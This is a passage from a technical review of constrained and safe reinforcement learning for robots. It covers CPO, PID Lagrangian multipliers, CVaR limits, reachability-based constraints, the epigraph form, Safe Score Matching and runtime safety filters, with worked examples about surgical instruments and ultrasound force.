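$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state. Those frequencies are unknown, so CPO substitutes $\rho_{\pi}$, the frequencies from the latest runs. The result is a surrogate, an estimate that is accurate when the two policies behave alike. CPO uses a surrogate for reward in the same way.

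CPO keeps the new policy close to the current one by restricting each update to a trust region, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most a small number $\delta$. This divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ.

With thousands of network weights, even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly. Let $x$ be the change in the weights, $g$ the gradient of the reward surrogate, $b$ the gradient of the cost surrogate, and $H$ a matrix that describes how quickly the divergence grows. CPO solves the approximation

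$$\max_{x}\ g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}x \le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta .$$

Suppose the network has two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$, so the step can be at most 0.1 long. Let $g = (1,1)$ and $b = (10,0)$, and let the current cost be 0.5 below the limit. The best step for reward alone is about $(0.071, 0.071)$, which would raise the cost by 0.71 and exceed the limit. CPO moves only 0.05 along the first weight and uses the rest of the allowed length on the second, giving about $(0.05, 0.087)$. The predicted gain in reward is about 3% smaller than with the reward-only step, and the predicted cost equals the limit.

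Because the approximation may be wrong, CPO then shortens the step until the surrogates, estimated from the sampled runs, satisfy the constraints.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region can meet the limit. If the current cost in the example were 2 above it, the robot would need to move 0.2 along the first weight, twice the permitted length. CPO then ignores reward and takes the recovery step

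$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b ,$$

which here is $(-0.1, 0)$ and lowers the predicted cost by 1. The policy is still over the limit after this update, so recovery can take several rounds.

Achiam and colleagues also bound how far one update can exceed the limit. If the update solves the problem with the surrogates exactly, then

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,m_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

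where $m_c$ is the size of the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The excess does not build up over successive updates, because each one starts from the current cost. The bound is very loose, though. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m_c = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140. If cost is at most 1 per step, total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would take a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-7}$, roughly twenty thousand times smaller.

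The evidence for CPO is therefore mostly experimental. In simulated running and collecting tasks, it brought cost almost directly to the limit, while a method with an ordinary multiplier often overshot or overcorrected. On the four-legged robot, the ordinary method seemed to satisfy the limit until the robot learned to run. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but the robot lost much of its reward.

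CPO did less well in later comparisons. Ray and colleagues found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) ran CPO on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its average cost ended above the limit on six. They note that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped after one to three million steps.

### Multipliers that react faster

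PPO-Lagrangian is a simple method that builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO discourages large updates by using an objective that doesn't improve further when an action's probability changes by more than a set fraction, often 20%. PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on the combined advantage $A^{\pi} - \lambda A_c^{\pi}$ and adjusts the multiplier with the update rule above. Because it adjusts the previous multiplier instead of calculating a new one for each update, as CPO does, the multiplier lags behind the policy.

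Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this lag as a control problem. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising for as long as cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling fast, and so it pushes the policy too far. They add two terms:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\max(0,\,e_k - e_{k-1})\big),\qquad e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d,$$

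where $I_k$ is the running sum, kept at or above zero, and the three $K$ values are settings. The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as cost falls. The derivative term responds when cost is climbing, which can raise the multiplier before the policy reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues reported that PID multipliers reduced oscillation and gave the best results on Safety Gym at the time. Sootla and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on their tasks, even after extensive tuning. In trials by Liu, Zhang and Cong, two learning algorithms ended above the limit in 7 of 16 cases with ordinary multipliers and in 5 of 16 with PID multipliers.

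### Acting before the policy reaches the limit

Some recent methods change when the pressure to reduce cost begins. An ordinary multiplier that starts at zero stays there while the policy is within its limit, so nothing slows the policy as it approaches. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the multiplier with a barrier that grows in advance. Let $u$ be the predicted cost minus the limit, which is negative when the policy is safe. They subtract

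$$\varphi_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{\log(-u)}{\tau} & \text{when } u \le -1/\tau^2,\\[6pt] \tau u + \dfrac{1 + 2\log\tau}{\tau} & \text{when } u > -1/\tau^2.\end{cases}$$

The slope of this function acts as the multiplier. With $\tau = 10$, the slope is 0.005 when cost is 20 below the limit, 0.1 when cost is 1 below and 1 when cost is 0.1 below. It reaches 10 just before the limit and stays there. This cap keeps training stable, but it also makes the barrier behave like a fixed penalty beyond the limit. If the task rewards violations more strongly than this penalty, the policy will still exceed its limit. The method also adds a small bonus for exploring near the boundary.

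Yang and colleagues tested the barrier method on four simulated robots with speed limits and set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained robot. The method's average cost ended below the limit on all four robots, while the average cost of a Lagrangian baseline ended above it on three. The baseline's results varied far more between training runs. On one robot with a limit of 450, its average cost was 515 with a 95% interval of ±294, compared with 432 ± 16 for the barrier method. The barrier method also earned more reward than the baseline on every robot.

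Liu, Zhang and Cong address the opposite case, when the policy has just returned to safety. An ordinary multiplier then falls, so reward dominates again and the policy drifts back over the limit. During training, if an action is unsafe according to a learned cost estimate, their method samples 16 or 64 small changes to it, picks a nearby action with lower predicted cost, and pulls the policy towards that action. A second multiplier controls the strength of this pull and can rise but never fall, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

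With this addition, one standard algorithm kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks, while the version with only an ordinary multiplier did so on four. On a navigation task called PointGoal, its average cost was 12.6, about half the limit, with a standard deviation of 16.7. Some runs must have exceeded the limit, because numbers between 0 and 25 that average 12.6 cannot have a standard deviation above 12.5.

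### Equal averages, unequal harm

The main objection to an average limit is that it does not distinguish frequent small violations from rare large ones, and a more stable multiplier does not change this. Suppose two policies press an instrument against tissue, and the cost of a run is the largest amount by which the force exceeds its permitted value. One policy exceeds the permitted force by 0.1 N in every run, while the other exceeds it by 10 N in one run out of 100 and stays within it in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 N.

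With a permitted force of 10 N, the first policy never presses harder than 10.1 N, while the second sometimes presses with 20 N. The two count as equally safe in a CMDP because their average costs are equal. Their Lagrangians therefore differ only in reward for any value of $\lambda$, so no rule for updating the multiplier can penalize the second policy more than the first.

A different cost function can help when someone knows how injury grows with force. Without that knowledge, the choice of function determines which policy looks safer. If the cost is the square of the excess force, the steady policy averages 0.01 and the erratic one averages 1. If the cost is 1 for any run over the permitted force, the steady policy averages 1 and the erratic one averages 0.01.

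The same problem appears in measured results. Sootla and colleagues recorded the spread of costs while training a simulated car to drive past hazards to a goal. One run in ten had a cost at or above the 90% quantile, and one in a hundred had a cost at or above the 99% quantile.

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
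| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Limit on the worst outcomes | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The PID multiplier had the lowest mean cost of the three methods with average limits, but the worst 99% quantile of any method in the table. Even the method in the last row had a few bad runs. At most 1% of its runs had any cost, so its mean of 0.22 implies that those runs averaged at least 22.

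### Limits on probability and on the worst outcomes

Supporters of constrained learning reply that a CMDP can limit something other than the mean. Let $Z$ be the cost of a whole run. A limit on probability requires

$$\mathbb{P}(Z > z) \le \alpha .$$

With $z = 1$ N and $\alpha = 0.001$, the steady policy passes, but the erratic one fails because it exceeds 1 N in one run out of a hundred. However, this limit ignores how far a run goes beyond $z$. A policy that exceeds the permitted force by 1.1 N once in a thousand runs passes, and so does one that exceeds it by 50 N equally often.

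Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of bad outcomes into account. It is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(p)\,dp ,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(p)$ is the cost that a fraction $p$ of runs do not exceed. For the steady policy, the CVaR is 0.1 N at every $\alpha$. For the erratic policy, it is 1 N for the worst 10% of runs and 10 N for the worst 1%. A limit of 0.5 N on the worst 1% therefore allows the first policy and excludes the second. It also limits probability: if $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le z$, then no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs can cost more than $z$.

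Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, show how little an average limit says about this tail. When cost cannot be negative, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs contributes at most the whole mean, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \frac{d}{\alpha}.$$

A limit of 0.1 N on the average force thus allows the worst 1% of runs to average 10 N, as they do under the erratic policy.

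Training can use an equivalent formula that turns CVaR back into an average:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{q}\Big\{\,q + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - q,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Keswani and colleagues take another approach. Their method learns the whole distribution of future cost, penalises the policy for the estimated CVaR, and updates the multiplier from the worst of its recent runs:

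$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{recent runs}] - d)\big).$$

Using real runs matters because a learned estimate that misses the tail would leave the multiplier too low. On ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, the method's average cost was below the limit on all ten and the lowest of the six methods on seven. These averages do not show how bad the worst runs were. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a limit of 0.1 collisions or other violations per run, every method ended above the limit.

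CVaR is still an average within the tail, so a policy that exceeds the permitted force by 10 N in one run out of 10,000 has a CVaR of 0.1 N for the worst 1% of runs, the same as the steady policy. Rare events are also hard to measure, since the worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run. Learned estimates can also be less accurate for small tails. Keswani and colleagues bound the error in CVaR by the typical error in the learned distribution divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so for the worst 1% of runs ($\alpha = 0.01$) the CVaR error can be ten times the typical error. The smallest tail in their tests of different tails was the worst 20%.

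### A force limit for robotic ultrasound

In *Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a CMDP to a physical robot. The robot slides an ultrasound probe along a patient's back to image the spine and assess scoliosis, an abnormal sideways curve. Firmer contact usually gives a clearer image, so rewarding only image quality encourages the policy to press harder.

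The policy observed the ultrasound image and chose a contact force, which a separate controller applied. Its reward increased with a second network's confidence in locating the spinous process, the bony ridge at the back of each vertebra. The safety cost represented force, with a maximum of 10 N. Duan and colleagues describe their policy as respecting "the hard constraints by expectation", which this report defines as a soft constraint.

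Each policy update starts like CPO's, with a linear approximation of the cost constraint. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights and $b$ the gradient of expected cost. The slack, or predicted distance from the limit, is

$$s(x) = d - J_c(\pi_k) - b^{\top}x .$$

CPO allows the slack to fall to zero. The ultrasound method uses a primal-dual interior-point update, which adds the barrier $-\mu\log s(x)$ to the quantity that it minimises and so keeps the solution inside the limit. The corresponding multiplier is

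$$\lambda = \frac{\mu}{s(x)} .$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.05 when the slack is 2, and rises to 1 when the slack is 0.1. The algorithm uses Newton's method to solve for the weights and the multiplier together, taking up to ten small steps per policy update. A separate rule sets the learning rate so that consecutive policies stay similar.

The experiments used a six-jointed arm and a phantom, an artificial torso containing a deformed spine. At the phantom's average stiffness of 195 newtons per metre, a force of 10 N would press the probe in by about 5 cm. The policy was trained separately at six places, three on the lower back and three higher up. Training started from a force of 0.5 N and lasted up to 100 updates, with five runs per update.

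In a preliminary test at two places, raising a constant force from 0.5 to 5 N made the images clearer and the spinous process easier to find. During training, unconstrained reinforcement learning exceeded 10 N at some of the six places, while the constrained method stayed below 10 N at all six. Duan and colleagues then fitted a smooth force profile to the learned values and scanned the whole back. They judged the resulting three-dimensional image comparable to that from unconstrained learning and good enough to assess scoliosis, but did not score its quality numerically.

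In those trials, the method learned to apply a useful force on hardware without exceeding the 10 N limit, though the phantom did not breathe or flinch as a patient might. The formal constraint applies to an expected discounted total, whereas 10 N is a limit on force at any one moment. The proofs cover steady improvement in image quality and the size of each policy change, but they do not bound the force on a patient.

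The policy's action was the force, so simply capping the command would also have kept the commanded force below 10 N. The study did not compare the method with such a cap. Constrained learning is easier to justify when the robot chooses a motion and the force depends on how the tissue responds, because capping the command then does not directly limit the force.

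## Training a policy to respect limits at every step

A constraint on every state removes the mismatch in the ultrasound study between a force limit for each moment and a formal constraint on an expected total. In the notation of *Safe Score Matching*, $h(s)$ is positive exactly when state $s$ breaks the rule, so the requirement is

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \quad\text{for every } t \ge 0 .$$

For the instrument near the blood vessel, $h$ can be the tip's depth inside the vessel in millimetres, with negative values when the tip is outside.

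The argument for constraining every step is that good average performance does not undo some harms, such as a torn blood vessel. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) make the same point about cars in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A collision takes a single time step, so a car has to keep its distance at every moment, not just on average. They also object that a suitable cost limit depends on engineering intuition and differs from task to task.

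### Why staying outside the vessel is not enough

Let the tip move straight towards the vessel at $v = 20$ mm/s, and let its strongest braking be $b = 100$ mm/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 100} = 2\ \text{mm}.$$

At 1 mm from the vessel, the tip still satisfies the constraint because $h = -1$, but no action can keep it out of the vessel. Even under full braking, it reaches the wall at about 14 mm/s and stops 1 mm inside.

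The viable set excludes such states because no sequence of actions from them can keep every hard constraint satisfied. Many papers call it the largest feasible set. A state with the tip at distance $g$ from the vessel and moving towards it is viable when $g \ge v^2/2b$. The tip needs 8 mm at 40 mm/s, four times as much as at 20 mm/s.

A policy therefore makes a violation unavoidable before it happens, and a cost applied only when the violation happens is too late to correct the mistake in that run. The policy also has to observe speed, because a single camera image may show where the tip is but not whether it can stop in time. At 1 mm from the vessel, a tip moving at 10 mm/s can still stop, but one moving at 20 mm/s cannot.

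Each policy also has its own feasible set, the states from which that policy stays safe. A policy that never brakes harder than half strength needs 4 mm to stop from 20 mm/s, so its feasible set is smaller than the viable set. Training has to find a policy that stays safe from as much of the viable set as possible and still does the task.

### A value that carries the worst moment backwards

To find these sets, control engineers use a value function that records the worst future moment:

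$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

If $V_h^{\pi}(s) \le 0$, the policy obeys the rule from $s$ onwards. The worst moment is either now or later, which gives a recursion over the next state $s'$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max\{h(s),\ V_h^{\pi}(s')\}.$$

If the robot chooses the safest action at every step, the recursion becomes

$$V_h^{*}(s) = \max\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h^{*}(s')\},$$

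and the viable set is exactly the set of states where $V_h^{*}(s) \le 0$. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability value, named after the differential equation it satisfies in continuous time. For the braking tip it is $v^2/2b - g$. At 20 mm/s the value is +1 mm when the tip is 1 mm from the vessel, and −1 mm when the tip is 3 mm away.

The value function for cost takes a sum, whereas this one takes a maximum. For example, suppose the tip moves through four states, from A to B to C to D, and then stays at D. It clips the edge of the vessel at C. Each step inside the vessel has a cost of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

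| State | $h$ (mm) | Reachability value | Cumulative cost | Discounted reachability value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| D | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2.00 |

The calculation runs backwards from D. The 2 mm intrusion at C passes back unchanged to B and A as the reachability value, while the cumulative cost shrinks with each step further from C. If C were 0.5 mm outside the vessel, the cumulative cost would be zero everywhere, but the reachability value would be −0.5 at A, B and C, which shows how close the tip comes to the vessel. Because the reachability value is a maximum, ten steps at a depth of 2 mm give the same value as one, so a sum is still the better measure of an injury that grows with time.

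The last column matters because learning algorithms rarely use the plain maximum. They need an update that pulls every starting estimate towards one answer, and as *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, researchers add a discount factor to obtain this property. The usual form is

$$V_h(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ V_h(s')\}.$$

Each step mixes a little of the present clearance into the value, which can hide a collision over a long approach. If the tip reaches A through a line of states that are all 3 mm clear, the values going back from A are 0.81, 0.43, 0.08 and −0.22. Four steps before A the value is negative, so the policy looks safe although it is certain to enter the vessel. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same error doesn't appear until about 500 steps back from A. *EpiFlow* (2026), a method that learns from recorded data, multiplies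 the safety term by the discount, so discounting cannot change the term's sign.

Computing exact values is impractical for most robots. With 50 grid points per variable, one position and one speed require 2,500 points, but a tip with three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates requires about 16 billion. Researchers therefore train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the value. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies finding the largest feasible set as the main difficulty in this kind of constrained training.

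### Adding the largest cost so far to the state

CMDP algorithms work with sums, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a way to write a maximum as one. They add to the state the largest cost so far, $M_t$, and count only increases in it:

$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\ 0\}.$$

If the excess force over four steps is 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 N, the increments are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, and they add up to the largest excess, 0.6 N. The constraint is then

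$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} D_t\Big] \le w,$$

where $H$ is the length of the run and $w$ the limit on the expected largest cost. There is no discounting, so a late violation counts in full.

The algorithm, SCPO, updates the policy inside a trust region as CPO does, but builds a safety margin into the constraint:

$$J_D(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}\big] + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}\ \le\ w .$$

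Here $A_D^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage for cost increments, summed over the states that the current policy visits, and $\epsilon_D$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. Solving this problem exactly keeps $J_D$ at or below $w$, whereas CPO's guarantee allows $J_D$ to exceed $w$ by some amount.

A limit of zero leaves almost no room for such an update, because the left side is an upper bound on a quantity that cannot be negative when costs are nonnegative. If an update is infeasible, the implementation tries a step that only reduces cost, then shorter steps, and finally accepts any step that lowers the predicted cost.

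Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO in simulation on robots ranging from a point mass to a humanoid, with every cost limit set to zero. SCPO brought the average cost close to zero on the point, swimmer, drone, four-legged and two-legged robots. CPO did not, and neither did a Lagrangian method or two methods that correct actions with a learned critic. On the humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per run than several other methods, because the robot took longer routes around the hazards.

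The guarantee still applies to an average over runs. The steady and erratic force policies described earlier both have an expected largest excess of 0.1 N, so SCPO's constraint cannot distinguish between them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations can still occur in use.

Their follow-up adds a measure of spread. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

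$$\mathbb{E}[D] + k\,\mathrm{Var}[D] \le w,$$

where $D$ is now the largest cost in a run. They prove that a run stays at or below the left side with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that the policies can have. The steady force policy has no variance and the erratic one has a variance of 0.99, so with $k = 1$ the left side is 0.1 for the steady policy and 1.09 for the erratic one. A limit of 0.5 admits only the steady policy.

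With $k = 10$, the probability is 99% when $\psi = 0.99$ but only 1% when $\psi = 0.0001$, and $k$ would have to be about 1,000 to bring it back to 99%. The same $k$ therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the policies under consideration include very consistent ones.

### Seeking reward only where safety is possible

Yu and colleagues keep the maximum and use the reachability value itself as the constraint. Their objective depends on whether the starting state $s_0$ is in the viable set $\mathcal{S}_f$:

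$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_r^{\pi}(s_0)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_0\in\mathcal{S}_f\} - V_h^{\pi}(s_0)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_0\notin\mathcal{S}_f\}\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_h^{\pi}(s_0)\le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state } s_0\in\mathcal{S}_f .$$

Here $V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected future reward. At 20 mm/s and 1 mm from the vessel, the policy should ignore reward and brake fully, which limits the tip's entry into the vessel to 1 mm. At 10 mm, it can move the tip freely toward the target. Within the viable set, it has to take the safest action only at the edge. A policy that only minimised $V_h$ would keep the tip as far from the vessel as possible and might never do the task.

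The viable set is unknown when training begins, so the algorithm uses a neural network to give each state its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$. In a viable state, the multiplier can settle at a finite value. In any other state, the constraint cannot be met, so the multiplier rises to a large cap and the safety term far outweighs the reward. Separate multipliers also address the uneven treatment of starting positions that Sootla and colleagues saw in methods with average limits.

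One test has the same physics as the braking tip, with a position, a velocity and a limited acceleration. The method learned a feasible set that closely matched a numerical solution. A comparison method that used a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, found a smaller set.

In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted band of heights. With the reachability method, the quadrotor ended with no violations and followed the circle accurately inside the band. With the barrier method, it also avoided violations but mostly flew horizontally. Versions trained with a fixed penalty or an average cost limit earned more reward by leaving the band. Yu and colleagues report that their reachability method causes more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

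### The epigraph form

Training with a Lagrange multiplier is unstable when the cost limit is zero. Because cost is never negative, the usual update can raise the multiplier but never lower it, and the policy's gradients grow with the multiplier. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) gives this instability as a reason to use the epigraph form, which has no multiplier.

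*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the derivation. Let $J(\pi)$ be a performance cost, such as the negative of total reward. The original problem is to minimise $J(\pi)$ subject to $V_h^{\pi}\le 0$. Introduce a number $z$ that $J$ may not exceed, and minimise $z$ instead:

$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_h^{\pi}\le 0,\quad J(\pi)\le z .$$

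Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of $V_h^{\pi}$ and $J(\pi)-z$ is at most zero, so the problem becomes

$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\ \max\{V_h^{\pi},\ J(\pi)-z\}\le 0 .$$

For a fixed $z$, the inner problem has no constraint, and reinforcement learning can solve it. The outer problem is a search over one number.

In a version of the two routes without randomness, the fast route earns 10, so $J=-10$, but it goes 1 mm into the vessel. The slow route earns 8 and stays 2 mm clear of it.

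| $z$ | Fast route | Slow route | Inner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | max(1, −3) = 1 | max(−2, −1) = −1 | Slow |
| −8 | max(1, −2) = 1 | max(−2, 0) = 0 | Slow |
| −9.5 | max(1, −0.5) = 1 | max(−2, 1.5) = 1.5 | Fast |

The smallest $z$ with a result of zero or less is −8, which gives the slow route and its reward of 8. Setting $z$ too low makes the policy unsafe. At −9.5, for example, no route gives a result of zero or less, and the solution to the inner problem is the route that enters the vessel.

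*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) confirms this in simulation. Values of $z$ below the best one caused many more violations, while values above it reduced violations but raised the performance cost. The policy takes $z$ as an input, so the robot has to find a suitable value for its current state. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, repeatedly halves an interval to find the value of $z$ at which the learned safety critic crosses zero. Any error in the critic therefore becomes an error in $z$. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) applies the epigraph form to an instrument that a surgeon and a robot control together.

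### Safe Score Matching

When a vessel lies directly ahead, an instrument can pass on the left or the right. Most reachability methods use a Gaussian policy, whose single bell curve cannot cleanly represent both options. *Safe Score Matching*, by Li, Kim and Herbert, uses a diffusion policy instead. Its policy refines random noise into an action in five steps and can represent several separate groups of good actions.

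The method adopts the objective of Yu and colleagues and turns it into a target for each action. Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after action $a$, and $Q_h(s,a)$ the worst future value of $h$. The target distribution is

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha\, Q_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a)\le 0\} & \text{if } s \text{ is viable},\\[4pt] \exp\big(-\beta\, Q_h(s,a)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

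where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly it favours the best actions. In a viable state, the policy prefers rewarding actions among those that keep it viable. Elsewhere it prefers actions that make the worst violation smaller. Training pushes the refinement steps in these directions and needs no Lagrange multiplier.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated quadrotors, an F-16 aircraft model and two walking or swimming robots with speed limits. It had the lowest tracking error on the planar quadrotor and the lowest final error on the three-dimensional one, and it stabilised the aircraft most often. On the walking or swimming robots, its predictions that a starting state was safe were correct more often than those of the other methods. On the planar quadrotor, whose path keeps returning to the boundary, a reachability method called RESPO predicted safety more reliably.

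The speed-limit tasks allow a direct comparison between limits at every step and limits on average cost. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit in a 1,000-step run. CAL and ALGD are Lagrangian methods with a limit of 25 on average cost, and RAC is a version of the method by Yu and colleagues. RESPO had ten times as much practice as the others. The figures are means over five training runs, with standard deviations for cost.

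| Method | Constraint | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Average | 31 | 27.9 ± 21.3 | 2,631 | 28.3 ± 12.5 |
| ALGD | Average | 49 | 6.5 ± 2.4 | 2,695 | 42.0 ± 39.7 |
| RAC | Every state | 75 | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 5,014 | 391.7 ± 536.3 |
| RESPO | Every state | 37 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 2,323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 |
| Safe Score Matching | Every state | 45 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 2,754 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

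Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks and earned only slightly less reward than the Lagrangian methods. RAC's results show that a hard constraint in the formulation does not guarantee a safe policy. In two of its five HalfCheetah runs, the learned multiplier fell to about zero, and the robot then broke the speed limit at almost every step.

Another experiment suggests that a good part of the improvement comes from the diffusion policy. On a navigation task, a Gaussian policy trained with an average cost limit of zero earned a reward of 29.0 with a cost of 5.67. A diffusion policy with the same kind of limit earned 36.3 with a cost of 1.27, close to Safe Score Matching's reward of 36.1 and cost of 1.00. About 6.5% of Safe Score Matching's runs on this task still contained a violation.

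Results on the three-dimensional quadrotor depended heavily on the critic. To judge whether a state is viable during training, the method checks for the safest action among a few candidates near the policy's own choice. With 8 candidates, the standard setting, the quadrotor broke a constraint in 11 of 500 test runs. With 32, it broke none, but the average final error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. At other settings, more candidates did not always help. Zero violations in 500 runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

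### What the guarantees assume

A state is viable exactly when $V_h^{*}(s)\le 0$, but a trained critic only approximates $V_h^{*}$. Li and colleagues prove that a known bound on the critic's error would be enough to identify states that are viable. If the critic is never wrong by more than 0.5 mm, then any state with an estimate of −0.5 mm or less is viable. They do not have such a bound, and in their experiments they accept every state with an estimate of zero or less.

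A bound is hard to obtain because the critic learns from its own estimates. In the worst case, an error of $e$ in each update grows to $e/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.999$, errors of 0.001 mm could therefore add up to 1 mm, the distance between the tip and the vessel in the braking example. A smaller $\gamma$ limits this growth but hides distant collisions, as in the chain. According to Zhao and colleagues (2024), no learned reachability method can yet estimate both the maximum and its error. They prefer their sum of increments because existing theory provides bounds for sums.

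Most of the theory also assumes deterministic dynamics. Yu and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum, and only for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that reachability analysis usually assumes a deterministic policy too.

The learning rule of Yu and colleagues averages over possible next states. This is harmless when there is only one, but when outcomes are random, the average can hide a rare violation. If an action leads to a 1 mm intrusion with probability 0.01 and to a clearance of 2 mm otherwise, the average is $0.01\times 1 + 0.99\times(-2) = -1.97$ mm. The action appears safe by almost 2 mm, although it punctures the vessel in one case out of a hundred. Li and colleagues name probabilistic and worst-case versions of the value, along with tests on real robots,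 as the next steps.

Zhao and colleagues state that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) supplies that knowledge through a simulator, which a safety filter uses to correct each unsafe action. The policy never experiences the violation, so its cost is the difference between how unsafe its own action would have been and how unsafe the corrected one is. SCPO's method limits the largest such cost in a run. The aim is a policy that stays safe once engineers remove the filter. Sun and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics and a simulator that matches the robot exactly. For the filter they use, they also assume a vehicle moving on a plane, very short time steps and no more than one dangerous obstacle at a time.

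## Blocking unsafe actions while the robot runs

Engineers can leave the safety filter in place after training to check each action that the policy proposes, whereas Sun and colleagues remove it.

### Why a separate filter helps

A filter can be much easier to analyse than a policy. The policy may be a neural network with many thousands of weights, while a filter for the instrument needs only the position of the tip, the location of the vessel and a model of how the tip moves. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a filter gets no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify the filter again when they change the controller, so a manufacturer could retrain a policy and keep the same filter.

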